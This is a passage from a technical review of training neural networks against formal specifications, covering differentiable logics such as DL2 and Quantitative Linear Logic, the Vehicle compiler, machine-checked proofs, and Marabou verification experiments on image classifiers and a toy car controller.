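So far the loss covers one pair of readings, whereas the specification covers all of them. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) write the training objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x, \hat y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\hat y, f_\theta(\hat x)) + \lambda \sup_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} [\![\varphi]\!](\hat y, f_\theta(x))\Big].$$

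This adds a second term, with weight $\lambda$, to the usual prediction loss. In that term, $[\![\varphi]\!]$ is the condition's score and "sup" is the largest value of that score in a small box around the training example $\hat x$. For the car, the box is always the whole square of readings. Taking the largest value is the right way to treat "for all", because one bad point makes such a statement false.

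In practice, gradient search approximates the largest value and can miss the worst point. Flinkow and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves.

A controller with a narrow fault shows how a loss of zero can mislead. Let

$$y = p_{\text{prev}} - 2x + 2\max(0,\ 1 - 10\,|x - 1|),$$

which a network can compute exactly with three ReLUs for the last term. The forecast is zero for almost all readings, but it rises to 2 when the current reading is 1 metre, which could put the car 75 centimetres off the road. It reaches the limit of 1.25 only when $x$ is within 3.75 centimetres of 1, a strip that covers about 1.2% of the square. Ten random samples all miss the strip about 89% of the time, and the loss is then exactly zero. The second query still has solutions, and a complete verifier will find one.

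Gradient search doesn't help here if it follows DL2's score. That score is zero wherever the requirement holds, so a sample that starts outside the strip has no gradient to follow. A score that also measured the distance to the limit inside the safe range would have a nonzero gradient anywhere within 10 centimetres of 1. With long enough steps, a batch of ten would then miss the fault about 73% of the time.

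With only two inputs, repeated sampling solves most of this problem. The chance that 60 fresh batches of plain random samples all miss the strip is about 0.1%, and training normally runs for thousands of batches. But the weights change after each batch, so earlier samples provide little evidence about the final network. Random sampling also becomes impractical with more inputs, because a fault that spans a tenth of the range of each of ten inputs fills only one ten-billionth of the region.

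### What the Agda proofs can cover

In the published Vehicle paper, Daggitt and colleagues say they have proved that both translations are sound and that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". They formalised these proofs in Agda. The early draft claimed equivalence without that qualification, and explained that this meant the property being verified is the one used in training. The published paper's short account doesn't define the general sense or say which logics the proofs cover, so the claim is hard to assess.

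A reasonable theorem for DL2 would be that a formula's score is zero exactly when the formula is true. This follows by induction, because a comparison scores zero exactly when it holds (with the extra rule for strict inequalities), and sums and products preserve this property. If the score for "for all" is the true worst case over the region, it is zero exactly when every point satisfies the condition. For the car, the worst-case loss would then be zero exactly when both queries return UNSAT.

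That theorem would be useful because it would rule out mistakes such as a missing `abs` or a reversed inequality. But it concerns the exact worst case over a region, and evaluating ten samples is not equivalent to evaluating the whole region. It also concerns exact arithmetic. According to the early draft, the proofs use rational numbers, whereas training runs in floating point.

The theorem also depends on the logic. Daggitt and colleagues list four fuzzy logics among Vehicle's options, in addition to DL2: Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. Fuzzy logics give each statement a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), which training is meant to raise. Yager's has an adjustable exponent. The other three combine the truth values $a$ and $b$ as follows:

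| Fuzzy logic | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | $\max(a, b)$ |
| Product | $ab$ | $a + b - ab$ |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(a + b - 1,\ 0)$ | $\min(a + b,\ 1)$ |

In Łukasiewicz logic, two half-true statements joined by "or" score 1, the value for complete truth, so a network could reach the best possible score without satisfying either one. When statements are joined by "and", truth values of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 0, and a small improvement in either leaves the result at 0, so training gets no signal.

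Affeldt and colleagues point out that only DL2, of the logics they study, includes comparisons between numbers. With a fuzzy logic, someone has to decide how quickly the truth value falls as the forecast goes further past its limit. If it falls from 1 to 0 over a metre, the requirement has a truth value of 0.55 when the excess is 0.45 metres. If it falls over half a metre, the value is 0.1. This choice affects training but has no counterpart in the query.

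Engineers can also define their own logic in Vehicle, but then they have to establish its soundness themselves. The manual's example gets two rules backwards. In its logic, 0 means true and larger numbers mean more false, but the rule for "equals" returns minus the distance between the two numbers. If a specification required two outputs to be equal and they differed by 2, the rule would return −2, which counts as better than true, so gradient descent would push them further apart. The rule for "not equal" is also reversed. The car's specification contains no equalities, so it would not be affected.

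### How much a small loss means

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues make a more basic objection. Fischer and colleagues had proved that a DL2 loss is zero exactly when the network satisfies the specification. Capucci and colleagues argue that this is of little use because in practice the loss never reaches exactly zero. The theorem also doesn't explain why reducing the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying its specification, although experiments suggest that it does. Three of the five authors also wrote the Vehicle paper, so they are partly criticizing their own earlier approach.

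Taken literally, "never" is too strong, because DL2's score is clipped at zero and the controller $y = p_{\text{prev}} - 2x$ has a loss of exactly zero everywhere. The objection is fairer for a network trained on real data. If the driver's example above had more than twice the weight of the logical loss, training would converge to a forecast between 1.25 and 1.5. The equivalence theorem would then show only that the network violates its specification, which the engineer already knew.

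A small positive DL2 loss is also hard to interpret. For the car, a worst-case loss of 0.01 means the forecast exceeds its limit by a centimetre. But if a specification contains an "or", a loss of 0.01 could be the product of two violations of 0.1, or of one of 10 and one of 0.001. Changing the units from metres to centimetres multiplies the car's loss by 100, but multiplies the loss for an "or" of two distances by 10,000. The queries have the same solutions in either unit.

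Capucci and colleagues conclude that the yes-or-no verdict is part of the problem. Two controllers whose worst forecasts are 1.249 and 1.251 behave almost identically, yet only one satisfies the requirement. They want to base neural network verification on a logic in which a requirement can be satisfied to a degree.

This describes many requirements well, including robustness, where somebody has often chosen a round number for the permitted change in the output. It describes the car's requirement less well. If the forecast can reach 1.26, the car can end up 3.01 metres from the centre and its sensor can read 3.26. The requirement doesn't cover that reading, so the proof by induction no longer covers the rest of the journey. An engineer could repair the proof by allowing an extra centimetre throughout, but would then need a new yes-or-no result for the wider limits.

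### Why no "and" has every desirable property

A logic with degrees of truth needs a suitable "and". Flinkow and colleagues report a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) that limits the options. It concerns three properties:

- An "and" is idempotent if "A and A" scores the same as A.
- It is associative if "(A and B) and C" scores the same as "A and (B and C)".
- It is shadow-lifting if it is differentiable and improving either part always improves the whole, so that each part gets a training signal.

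No operation on the real numbers has all three. The proof is short. Write the operation as $\circ$, take two different numbers $a$ and $b$, and let $c = a \circ b$. By associativity and idempotence,

$$a \circ c = a \circ (a \circ b) = (a \circ a) \circ b = a \circ b.$$

Shadow-lifting makes the operation strictly increasing in its second argument, so $a \circ c = a \circ b$ only if $c = b$. The same reasoning for the first argument gives $c = a$. But $a$ and $b$ are different, so the three properties are incompatible.

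Each logic therefore lacks a desirable property. If larger scores are worse, the most direct "and" takes the larger of two violations. This is idempotent and associative, but if the violations are 0.45 and 0.3, reducing the second to 0.1 doesn't change the result. DL2 adds the violations, so its loss falls when either one does, but addition isn't idempotent. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity in their "and" for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for requirements that unfold over time. Their "and" behaves somewhat like a weighted average. Even a plain average isn't associative, since averaging 0 with 0 and the result with 1 gives 0.5, but averaging 0 with 1 and the result with 0 gives 0.25.

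These compromises matter in a specification language because engineers reorganise specifications to make them easier to read, which can change the loss without changing what the queries mean. If two helper functions in a 300-line specification both include the forecast limit, DL2 gives that condition twice the weight in training, although repeating it doesn't change which networks pass the queries. If the loss uses an "and" that isn't associative, moving two of three conditions into a helper function could also change the loss.

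### A soft "and"

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) gives up idempotence, but lets the engineer decide how much. Its scores run from −∞ (completely true) to +∞ (completely false), and Flinkow and colleagues define its "and" and "or" as

$$a \text{ and } b = \tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right), \qquad a \text{ or } b = -\tfrac{1}{p}\log\!\left(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\right).$$

As the hardness $p$ grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two scores and "or" approaches the smaller. At any finite $p$, both operations are smooth, associative and shadow-lifting. "A and A" scores $a + (\log 2)/p$ instead of $a$, so at $p = 10$ a repeated violation of 0.45 scores 0.52, compared with 0.90 in DL2.

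QLL also has a second "and", plain addition, for conditions that draw on separate evidence. The distinction between the two comes from linear logic, in which one cannot freely copy or discard an assumption. Negation reverses the sign. Flinkow and colleagues chose these operations because machine learning already uses them. Prediction losses are usually summed, and the expression with logarithms and exponentials is a standard smooth substitute for a maximum.

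For the car, suppose each comparison scores the signed distance past its limit. The two scores are then $F - 1.25$ and $-1.25 - F$, and both are negative when the requirement holds. At $p = 1$, the forecast of 1.7 scores 0.48, close to DL2's 0.45. But a forecast of 1.2, which is allowed, gives

$$\log\!\left(e^{-0.05} + e^{-2.45}\right) \approx +0.04.$$

The score is positive even though the requirement holds. It falls below zero only when the forecast is within about 1.155, so at this hardness the loss corresponds to a limit about 9 centimetres stricter than the query's.

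A higher $p$ reduces the error. The soft "and" of two scores is at most $(\log 2)/p$ above the larger one, a bound of 0.69 at $p = 1$ and 0.07 at $p = 10$. At $p = 10$ the forecast of 1.2 scores −0.05, almost exactly its distance from the limit. But the right $p$ depends on the units. Using $p = 1$ with distances in centimetres has the same effect as using $p = 100$ with distances in metres, so an engineer who changes the units without adjusting $p$ also changes how closely the loss follows the requirement.

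The error in a soft "and" is safe, because a negative score still guarantees that every part holds. A soft "or" can give a negative score even when neither alternative holds. At $p = 1$, for example, two alternatives that both miss their limits by 0.3 get a joint score of −0.39. A negative score for a specification with an "or" therefore guarantees satisfaction only in the limit of infinite hardness, where the operations become the ordinary maximum and minimum and one of the two parts again loses its training signal.

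Softness also affects where training stops. When the QLL score at $p = 1$ replaces the DL2 loss in the example with the driver's correction of −0.5, the minimum moves from $y = -0.75$ to about −0.90. The forecast is then 1.10, which is 15 centimetres below the limit. The gradient doesn't vanish at the limit, so training keeps pushing the forecast towards zero. Flinkow and colleagues count this as an advantage of QLL over DL2 and the fuzzy logics, and in their tests networks trained with QLL also passed the verifier more often.

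But the same push also changes forecasts that already met the requirement. If the driver had chosen −1 instead, the forecast would have been 1.0, which is permitted. The DL2 loss would have left it there, while the soft score would have moved it to about 0.70. This hardly matters for a car on an empty road, but it would make a controller with other goals somewhat less accurate, even though the controller already met the requirement.

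### The adequacy theorem

QLL gives a more precise meaning to a loss above zero. Ordinary logic only distinguishes statements that have a proof from those that don't, while QLL gives every proof a number called its validity. Calculating the validity starts from the values of the axioms, and each rule of inference specifies how to combine the values of the statements it uses. A statement's provability is the highest validity that its proofs reach or approach.

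Capucci and colleagues state their adequacy theorem as

$$e^{-[\![\varphi]\!]} = |\vdash \varphi|_{\mathbb{T}}.$$

On the left, $[\![\varphi]\!]$ is the loss compiled from the specification $\varphi$. The right side is the provability of $\varphi$ in $\mathbb{T}$, a set of axioms specific to the verification problem. A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, and the provability falls smoothly as the loss rises. For one pair of readings at $p = 1$, with each comparison's score as its axiom, the forecast of 1.7 has a provability of about 0.62 and the forecast of 1.2 has one of about 0.96. The theorem holds at every value of the loss, so the objection to results that hold only at zero does not apply to it.

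It doesn't bring the loss much closer to the verifier, though. Marabou returns SAT or UNSAT, so someone has to choose the provability at which a specification counts as true. Capucci and colleagues discuss two thresholds. If any provability above 0 counts, the forecast of 1.7 passes, which is useless for the car. If the threshold is 1, the forecast of 1.2 fails at $p = 1$, although the verifier would accept it. Capucci and colleagues also prove that provability approaches that of a standard form of linear logic as $p$ goes to infinity, but training needs a finite $p$.

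The other restriction is more serious. The theorem covers propositional specifications, which have "and", "or" and "not" but no quantifiers, while the car's specification begins with "for all". An engineer could replace the quantifier with a soft "and" over a finite grid, but small errors then accumulate. On the one-centimetre grid of 423,801 pairs, the ideal controller scores −1.25 on each of 847,602 comparisons. Their soft "and" is

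$$-1.25 + \frac{\log 847{,}602}{p} \approx -1.25 + \frac{13.65}{p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is 12.4, a large loss for a perfect controller, and the score becomes negative only when $p$ exceeds about 10.9. Even then, the grid gives no certainty about the points in between. Flinkow and colleagues keep the quantifier outside the logic in their experiments and use gradient search to find the worst point, so their loss can miss violations just as any other loss that relies on sampling can.

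### Checking the logics in Rocq

A compiler that offers several logics needs reliable information about each. Affeldt and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, to put the four fuzzy logics, DL2 and the STL-based logic into a common framework. They defined one syntax for all the logics and used types to restrict each logic to the formulas it can handle. This let them state the same property for every logic and try to prove it.

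The 2026 work by Affeldt and colleagues extends a 2024 conference paper. The accompanying code, *Formalisation of Differentiable Logics in Coq*, contains theorems about idempotence, associativity, soundness and shadow-lifting for the different logics. The extension adds proof rules for DL2 and for the infinitely hard version of the STL-based logic, with machine-checked proofs that the rules are sound. It also confirms that the STL-based "and" approaches the minimum as its hardness parameter grows. Affeldt and colleagues argue that the version with finite hardness, which is the one suited to training, is unlikely to have comparable rules.

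Affeldt and colleagues report that the formalisation let them find and fix errors in earlier literature. They also supplied missing parts of the proofs of shadow-lifting, which required adding a general version of L'Hôpital's rule to Rocq's mathematical library. These were published results about one-line formulas, so errors in longer, hand-written losses would not be surprising.

Affeldt and colleagues showed on paper, not in Rocq, that some of the logics lack shadow-lifting. Their proofs are about the mathematical definitions of the logics and do not cover Vehicle's compiler, which is a separate program written in Haskell. They do not cover QLL either, but Capucci and colleagues credit Janis Bailitis with a separate mechanisation of its proof rules.

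## Does training on the compiled loss make verification succeed?

A network trained on a correct loss may still violate the requirement, and only experiments can show how often such networks pass the verifier. Researchers working on Vehicle have mostly run these experiments on image classifiers, partly because the training data for ACAS Xu are not public. An image classifier has no single region to verify, so they measure verified satisfaction, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the property holds everywhere in a small region around the image.

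### Training for one property and verifying another

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four versions of robustness. Each makes a demand on every input $x$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image $\hat x$:

- Classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the correct class exceeds a fixed threshold.
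- Standard robustness: the output moves by at most $\delta$, so $\|f(x) - f(\hat x)\| \le \delta$.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output moves at most $L$ times as far as the input, so $\|f(x) - f(\hat x)\| \le L\,|x - \hat x|$.

The experiments used two sets of small images, Fashion-MNIST's clothing and a collection of German traffic signs. For each set, one network was trained on examples only and three more with an added DL2 loss, one each for strong classification robustness, standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness. The networks had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons to keep verification manageable for Marabou, which then checked 200 test images with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table shows the percentage of images for which Marabou verified each property, with clothing first and traffic signs second. It omits Lipschitz robustness, which none of the networks satisfied for any image.

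| Property verified | Examples only | Strong classification loss | Standard loss | Lipschitz loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

Training for a property other than the one being verified helped very little. The network trained for standard robustness provably satisfied that property on 65.8% of the clothing images, but it provably kept the correct class on only 2.0%. This is partly because standard robustness let each score change by up to $\delta$, which was 10 on a scale from −100 to 100. The correct class could fall by 10 while a rival rose by 10, which would erase a lead of almost 20 without violating the property.

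Cordeiro and colleagues cite this paper to argue for one language that compiles to both a training loss and a verifier query, and Affeldt and colleagues cite it to argue against translating properties by hand. The paper does show that a mismatch between training and verification does considerable harm, but Casadio and colleagues created the mismatches deliberately.

Networks trained with the strong classification loss did badly even on ordinary classification robustness, which the strong property was meant to imply. The loss used a threshold of 0.52, which makes sense for probabilities because a class with more than half of the probability must be the largest. But these networks produced unnormalised scores, since Marabou could not handle the function that turns scores into probabilities. The paper doesn't make clear whether the loss compared these raw scores with 0.52. If it did, another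 class could score higher even when the correct class met the threshold.

### A stricter loss than the query

Training on the Lipschitz loss made standard robustness easier to verify than training on the standard loss, even though the standard loss matched the query. The verifier proved standard robustness for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs with the Lipschitz loss, compared with 65.8% and 24.0% with the standard loss.

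The Lipschitz property was much stricter than standard robustness. With $L = 10$, the output for an input at the edge of the region, 0.1 away from the image, may change by at most $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, whereas standard robustness allowed a change of 10. Training towards the Lipschitz property failed to achieve it, but evidently kept the outputs well within the looser limit. Casadio and colleagues recommend deliberately training for the stronger property and verifying the weaker one. Each of their figures comes from a single network, so the small differences may be due to chance, but this difference is large and appears in both sets of pictures.

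This complicates the case for using a single specification. Training on a loss compiled from the verified property would have produced the worse network. To get the better one, the engineer would have to specify a stricter property for training than for verification.

A specification language such as Vehicle can support this. The engineer could make the car's forecast limit a parameter, then compile the loss with a limit of 1 and the queries with the required 1.25. The loss and the queries would still share the rest of the specification, including the rescaling and the range of readings. Any controller that met the training limit everywhere, or missed it by up to 25 centimetres, would pass the queries.

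Casadio and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training, which needs no logic. It protected against attacks on standard robustness better than the standard loss did, but it reduced accuracy on traffic signs from 92.4% to 83.5%, while the standard loss raised accuracy slightly to 93.3%. They didn't run Marabou on the adversarially trained network, so their results don't show which method leads to more proofs.

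### High scores against attacks

Verification is slow, so some later work attacked the trained networks instead of verifying them. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) did this in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* for the digit classifier and the gliding drone described at the start. With a DL2 loss, the digit network's constraint security rose from 0.49% to 92.38%, while its accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. A fuzzy-logic loss gave nearly the same constraint security, 92.18%, but accuracy fell to 86.27%.

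The drone results look even better. For the requirement to pitch down, DL2 raised constraint security from 34.38% to 98.44%, which is probably 63 cases out of 64, since all the drone percentages are multiples of 1/64. For a second requirement, to keep the control setting in a middle range when the drone is close to its path at a suitable angle, constraint security rose from 0% to 95.31%.

These gains came with some loss of precision. The controller's output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193, and without a logical loss its typical error was about 3% of that range. Training for Lipschitz robustness with DL2 raised the error to about 15%, and the property still failed under attack in more than a quarter of cases. Robustness has to be considered together with error, because a controller that always produced the same output would be perfectly Lipschitz robust but unable to steer.

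In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found that the weight on the logical loss is hard to tune and strongly affects how well each logic works. The 2025 framework therefore sets the weight automatically during training.

Flinkow and colleagues did not verify any of these networks. They acknowledge that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees. They generated the losses with their own software because Vehicle's training algorithm was not yet finished.

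### Eight ways to train and one verifier

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues compared networks trained in eight ways and ran Marabou on them. One group learned from examples only. The others also had a logical loss, built with DL2, one of four fuzzy logics (Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager), the logic based on STL, or QLL.

The study used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. Its main text covers four properties. The first two are strong classification robustness and classification robustness. The third requires that a small change to a picture not make the network prefer any kind of footwear to the correct kind of clothing, or any kind of clothing to the correct kind of footwear. The fourth, Exactly-One, requires the network to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair on a die. The appendix adds a weaker version, Not-Both, which forbids predicting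 two opposite faces together.

All the networks were small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by two ordinary layers. Flinkow and colleagues trained each one for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and repeated every configuration with five random seeds. They scaled the logical loss so that its gradient was always half the size of the prediction loss's gradient, and did not tune this ratio for each logic. They limited Marabou to 30 seconds per case and verified only a sample of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

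The table gives average verified satisfaction in percent, with the hardness parameter of STL and QLL set to 5. A dash marks combinations without a reported result.

| Property and data | $\varepsilon$ | Examples only | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification, digits | 0.1 | 2.0 | 24.2 | – | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Strong classification, clothing | 0.2 | 0.0 | 15.2 | – | 99.0 | 99.0 |
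| Classification, digits | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Classification, clothing | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Clothing/footwear | 0.1 | 19.0 | 31.0 | – | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Exactly-One, dice | 4/255 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Not-Both, dice | 4/255 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 73.5 | 69.7 |

A logical loss can therefore affect verification greatly, but several of these losses had almost no effect. Every column in a row used the same property, so translating it faithfully into a loss was clearly not enough.

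### An attack with no slope to follow

Results from the fuzzy logics show that testing a network with an attack can greatly overstate its robustness. For classification robustness on digits, the network trained with Gödel logic had a constraint security of 94.7% under attack, but Marabou proved the property for none of the images. It left only 0.4% undecided, so it found a counterexample for nearly all of them.

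The attack used the same Gödel loss as the training. In these logics, the comparison "the correct class scores at least as high as this rival" has a truth value of exactly 1 whenever it holds, even if only narrowly. A search that starts from a correctly classified image therefore has no gradient to follow. Constraint security under this attack was 94.7%, and random samples passed in 95.3% of cases, so the attack found hardly more violations than random sampling did. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks using a QLL loss, constraint security fell to 0.3%.

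Training uses the same search to find bad inputs, so it had little to correct. On the Not-Both property, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the networks trained on examples only, to the last digit, in verified satisfaction, spread across seeds and share left undecided. The logical losses probably had no effect on those networks.

DL2 has a milder form of the problem. On the same digit property, its constraint security was 70.4% against its own attack and 23.1% against the QLL attack. The 2025 paper doesn't specify which loss guided its attacks. If the attacks used the training loss, the paper's 92% figures may be too high in the same way.

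For networks trained with QLL, the two measures were much closer. Attacks found no violation for 67.8% of the digit images, while Marabou proved the property for 46.0% and left 30.0% undecided. Since every violation an attack finds is real, the true share of images that satisfy the property probably lies between 46% and 68%. An engineer can therefore use a well-chosen attack as a first check that takes little compute, provided that the attack's loss has a nonzero gradient where the requirement holds.

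### What happens after the requirement is met

Strong classification robustness allows the cleanest comparison in the study, because it contains no "and" or "or". It requires only that the correct class's score $y_c$ be at least $\delta$. The losses are

$$\text{DL2: } \max(\delta - y_c,\ 0), \qquad \text{STL and QLL: } \delta - y_c.$$

STL and QLL give the same formula here, so their results are identical. DL2 differs only by the clip at zero, yet its verified satisfaction on digits was 24.2%, compared with 93.4% for STL and QLL. With a threshold of 0.7, the DL2 loss is zero once the worst score the search has found reaches 0.7, so training no longer raises that score. Training with STL or QLL keeps raising it, which creates a margin for points the search missed.

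The property is weak, however, because a network can satisfy it by adding 100 to all ten scores. That changes neither the predicted class nor the probabilities, so it leaves the usual prediction loss unchanged. The correct class's score would then exceed the threshold almost everywhere, even where another class scored higher. A verified satisfaction of 93.4% is therefore no evidence that the network resists misclassification. A compiler would reproduce this weakness in both the loss and the query.

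Removing the clip can't fully explain QLL's success, because the STL loss has no clip either and led to no proofs of classification robustness. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the gradient of the STL "and" often differs considerably from that of a true maximum, while the gradient of the QLL "and" stays closer. They also say their experiments cannot separate the effect of a loss's range from the effect of approximating the maximum and minimum, and they call their inability to explain QLL's behaviour the work's biggest limitation.

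### Clothing, footwear and dice

The clothing/footwear property provides the strongest evidence for QLL on a requirement that combines several conditions. Marabou proved the property in 87.2% of cases for the QLL networks and 31.0% for the DL2 networks. The time limit alone cannot explain this gap. Marabou left 36.6% of the DL2 cases undecided on average, but the QLL attack found violations in about 38% of the DL2 cases, so the property holds in at most about 62% of them.

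The result for training on examples only is less certain. Its average of 19.0% has a standard deviation of zero across five seeds, which looks like an error in the table because the same networks varied by 11 points when the region was half as large. Attacks show that the true figure is at most about 36%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the 19.0%.

Lowering the hardness to $p = 1$ worked even better for this property, with QLL reaching 97.4% and a standard deviation of only 2.5. The soft "and" of three comparisons, one for each kind of footwear, can exceed the largest of them by $(\log 3)/p$. If the three footwear classes tie, the correct class must lead them by 1.10 at $p = 1$ but by only 0.22 at $p = 5$ before the loss turns negative. The softest version therefore requires the widest margin, which may be why it verified best. Accuracy, however, fell from 87.4% to 84.4%.

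No single hardness was best throughout. For Not-Both, QLL did best at $p = 2$, with 82.9%, while STL reached 82.4% at its softest setting. At a hardness of 5, STL was slightly ahead of QLL on this property, which contradicts the paper's claim that QLL beat every other logic in all the experiments. The differences are far smaller than the variation between seeds. Affeldt and colleagues argue more generally that empirical comparisons cannot establish in a principled way which logic suits training, and the objection is fair given how much these results depend on the property and the setting.

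Exactly-One was hard for every method. QLL's 14.7% is 10 of the 68 test photographs. Its lead over training on examples only is 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.4, so even that could be chance. Results may differ from Not-Both because a network that cannot tell whether a photograph shows a 2 or a 5 can satisfy Not-Both by predicting neither, while Exactly-One requires it to choose. Exactly-One also had only 272 training photographs.

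### How much depends on the seed and the region

Results varied widely between runs. On digits, QLL averaged 46.0% with a standard deviation of 23.2, and DL2 averaged 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6. Five runs with 49%, 3%, 0%, 0% and 0% would produce DL2's average and standard deviation, so its result may come almost entirely from one lucky run. An engineer who needs a single network could train several and keep the best, but five runs are too few to estimate how many to train.

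The size of the region matters as much. In an example from Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* with 500 Fashion-MNIST images, the share of successful proofs falls from 82.6% to 29.8%, 3.8% and finally zero as the region grows. Flinkow and colleagues checked their networks again on regions half as large as those used in training. For classification robustness on digits, QLL's verified satisfaction rose from 46.0% to 88.2%, and its standard deviation fell to 2.7.

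This agrees with the Lipschitz result of 2021. An engineer can also aim for more than the requirement by training on a larger region than the query covers. For the car, the training samples could come from readings within ±3.5 while the queries keep ±3.25.

The car's requirement covers a single region, and the controller passes only if both queries return UNSAT. A narrow fault that would make an image classifier fail on one test image would therefore make the controller fail altogether. But the controller's two inputs are much easier to cover than an image's 784, and the vancomycin controller passed verification in Marabou without a logical loss. The 2025 drone study tested only with attacks, and the 2021 and 2026 studies used only images, so none of the three shows whether a logical loss helps a controller pass verification.

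### A compiled loss that engineers already write by hand

For classification robustness, QLL's loss turns out to be a familiar one. The property says that the correct class $c$ scores at least as high as every class $i$, so each comparison contributes $y_i - y_c$. Their soft "and" is

$$\frac{1}{p}\log\sum_i e^{p(y_i - y_c)} \;=\; -\frac{1}{p}\log\frac{e^{p y_c}}{\sum_i e^{p y_i}}.$$

At $p = 1$, the right-hand side is cross-entropy, the standard prediction loss for classifiers. Minimising it at the worst nearby input is ordinary adversarial training. The experiment used $p = 5$, which multiplies the scores by 5 before taking the cross-entropy and divides the result by 5. So the best result on this property came from a close variant of a loss that engineers have long written by hand.

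That supports QLL's choice of operations that machine learning already uses. It also weakens the comparison with training on examples only, which involved no adversarial search. The study did not include ordinary adversarial training as a separate condition, so the gain from 0% to 46.0% combines the effects of the search and the logic.

A compiler is more useful where no standard loss exists. The requirement on clothing and footwear calls for a formula that counts only the other group's classes as rivals. An engineer could write this formula in a line or two, but would have to work it out first, and again if the requirement changed.

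Certified training is also missing from the comparisons. It minimises an upper bound on the worst violation, so the verifier should find fewer counterexamples. The 2025 paper suggests adding it to the framework in future work, and the 2026 study does not test it. A fair test would apply certified training and compiled-loss training to the same property and network with the same amount of computing, then compare accuracy, verified satisfaction and the share of cases the verifier leaves undecided.

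None of these experiments isolates the effect of generating both the loss and the query from one text. In the 2026 study, the losses came from a separate PyTorch framework and the queries went through Vehicle, so someone had to write the same formula for each property in both. The results support training and verifying against closely related properties, which careful engineers could also do by hand.

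Compiling the loss and the verifier query from one requirement can help only by preventing mistakes and saving work. Comparing a network trained on a compiled loss with one trained on a handwritten loss would not measure that benefit. If both losses compute the same function, training from the same starting point produces the same weights. If they differ, the comparison measures the difference between two formulas, and a skilled engineer's formula may well be better. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give the same written requirements to engineers with and without a compiler, then count the mismatches between loss and query and the hours spent finding them. The studies by Casadio and colleagues in 2021 and by Flinkow and colleagues in 2025 and 2026 measured networks, not engineers' mistakes or hours.

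## Does a common origin strengthen the trace from requirement to weights?

The weight file for the car's controller is a list of numbers with no visible connection to driving. To trace it to the requirement, an auditor has to go through a specification, a loss, a training run, a query, a verdict and the program in the car. Vehicle generates the loss and the query from the specification, but the other links depend on people, scripts and other tools.

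### The chain, link by link

The table describes the chain for a team that uses Vehicle and also completes the Agda proof.

| Link | What someone has proved | What Vehicle records | What the team has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement to specification | The specified limits keep the modelled car on the road | A hash of the specification | The model of the car, the units |
| Specification to loss | The translation is sound | Nothing | The installed compiler, the search for bad readings |
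| Loss to training run | Nothing | Nothing | The training script |
| Training run to weight file | Nothing | Nothing | The export to the ONNX format |
| Specification to query | The translation is sound | The queries | The installed compiler |
| Query and weight file to verdict | Nothing, unless someone checks a certificate | A true-or-false result, a hash of the weight file | The verifier |
| Verdict to deployed program | Nothing | Nothing | The copy of the weights, the rescaling code, the arithmetic |

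The specification compiles into a loss, which is meant to shape the weights during training, and into queries, which the verifier uses to reach a verdict about those weights. Their common origin links the loss to the queries, but it doesn't establish that training used the loss or that the car runs the weights the verifier examined.

Even the two translations need some trust, because their soundness proofs don't show that the installed compiler implements them correctly. The loss and the queries also share code besides the type-checker, since the same algorithm expands definitions for both, according to Daggitt and colleagues.

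The next link in the trace is an ordinary training script. The training loop in Daggitt and colleagues' paper minimises only the compiled loss, but a real project would normally add a prediction loss and choose a weight for each. In the handwritten loss at the start, setting `lam` to 1 removes the requirement from training. Compiling the penalty wouldn't prevent this, because `lam` is outside the specification.

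### What the proof cache records

The strongest recorded link is between the weight file and the verdict. Agda users may run the type-checker several times a minute, far too often to verify the network each time, so the Agda proof relies on a result that Vehicle stores in a folder called the proof cache.

The cache contains the queries, a plan for combining their answers, the result and any counterexamples. An index file records the locations and hashes of the specification, networks and datasets. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file, so changing a single weight almost certainly changes the hash. When Agda checks the proof, Vehicle recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. If an engineer retrains the controller and overwrites its file, the Agda proof fails until someone verifies the new weights.

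The hash covers only the file at the recorded location, so this protection doesn't extend to a different copy in the car. Vehicle's manual also warns that `verify` loads the network from disk repeatedly and does not detect changes during a run. If a training job replaced the file between the car's two queries, each query would run on a different network. A later check would probably detect the replacement, unless someone had restored the old file by then. Verifying a read-only copy avoids changes during a run.

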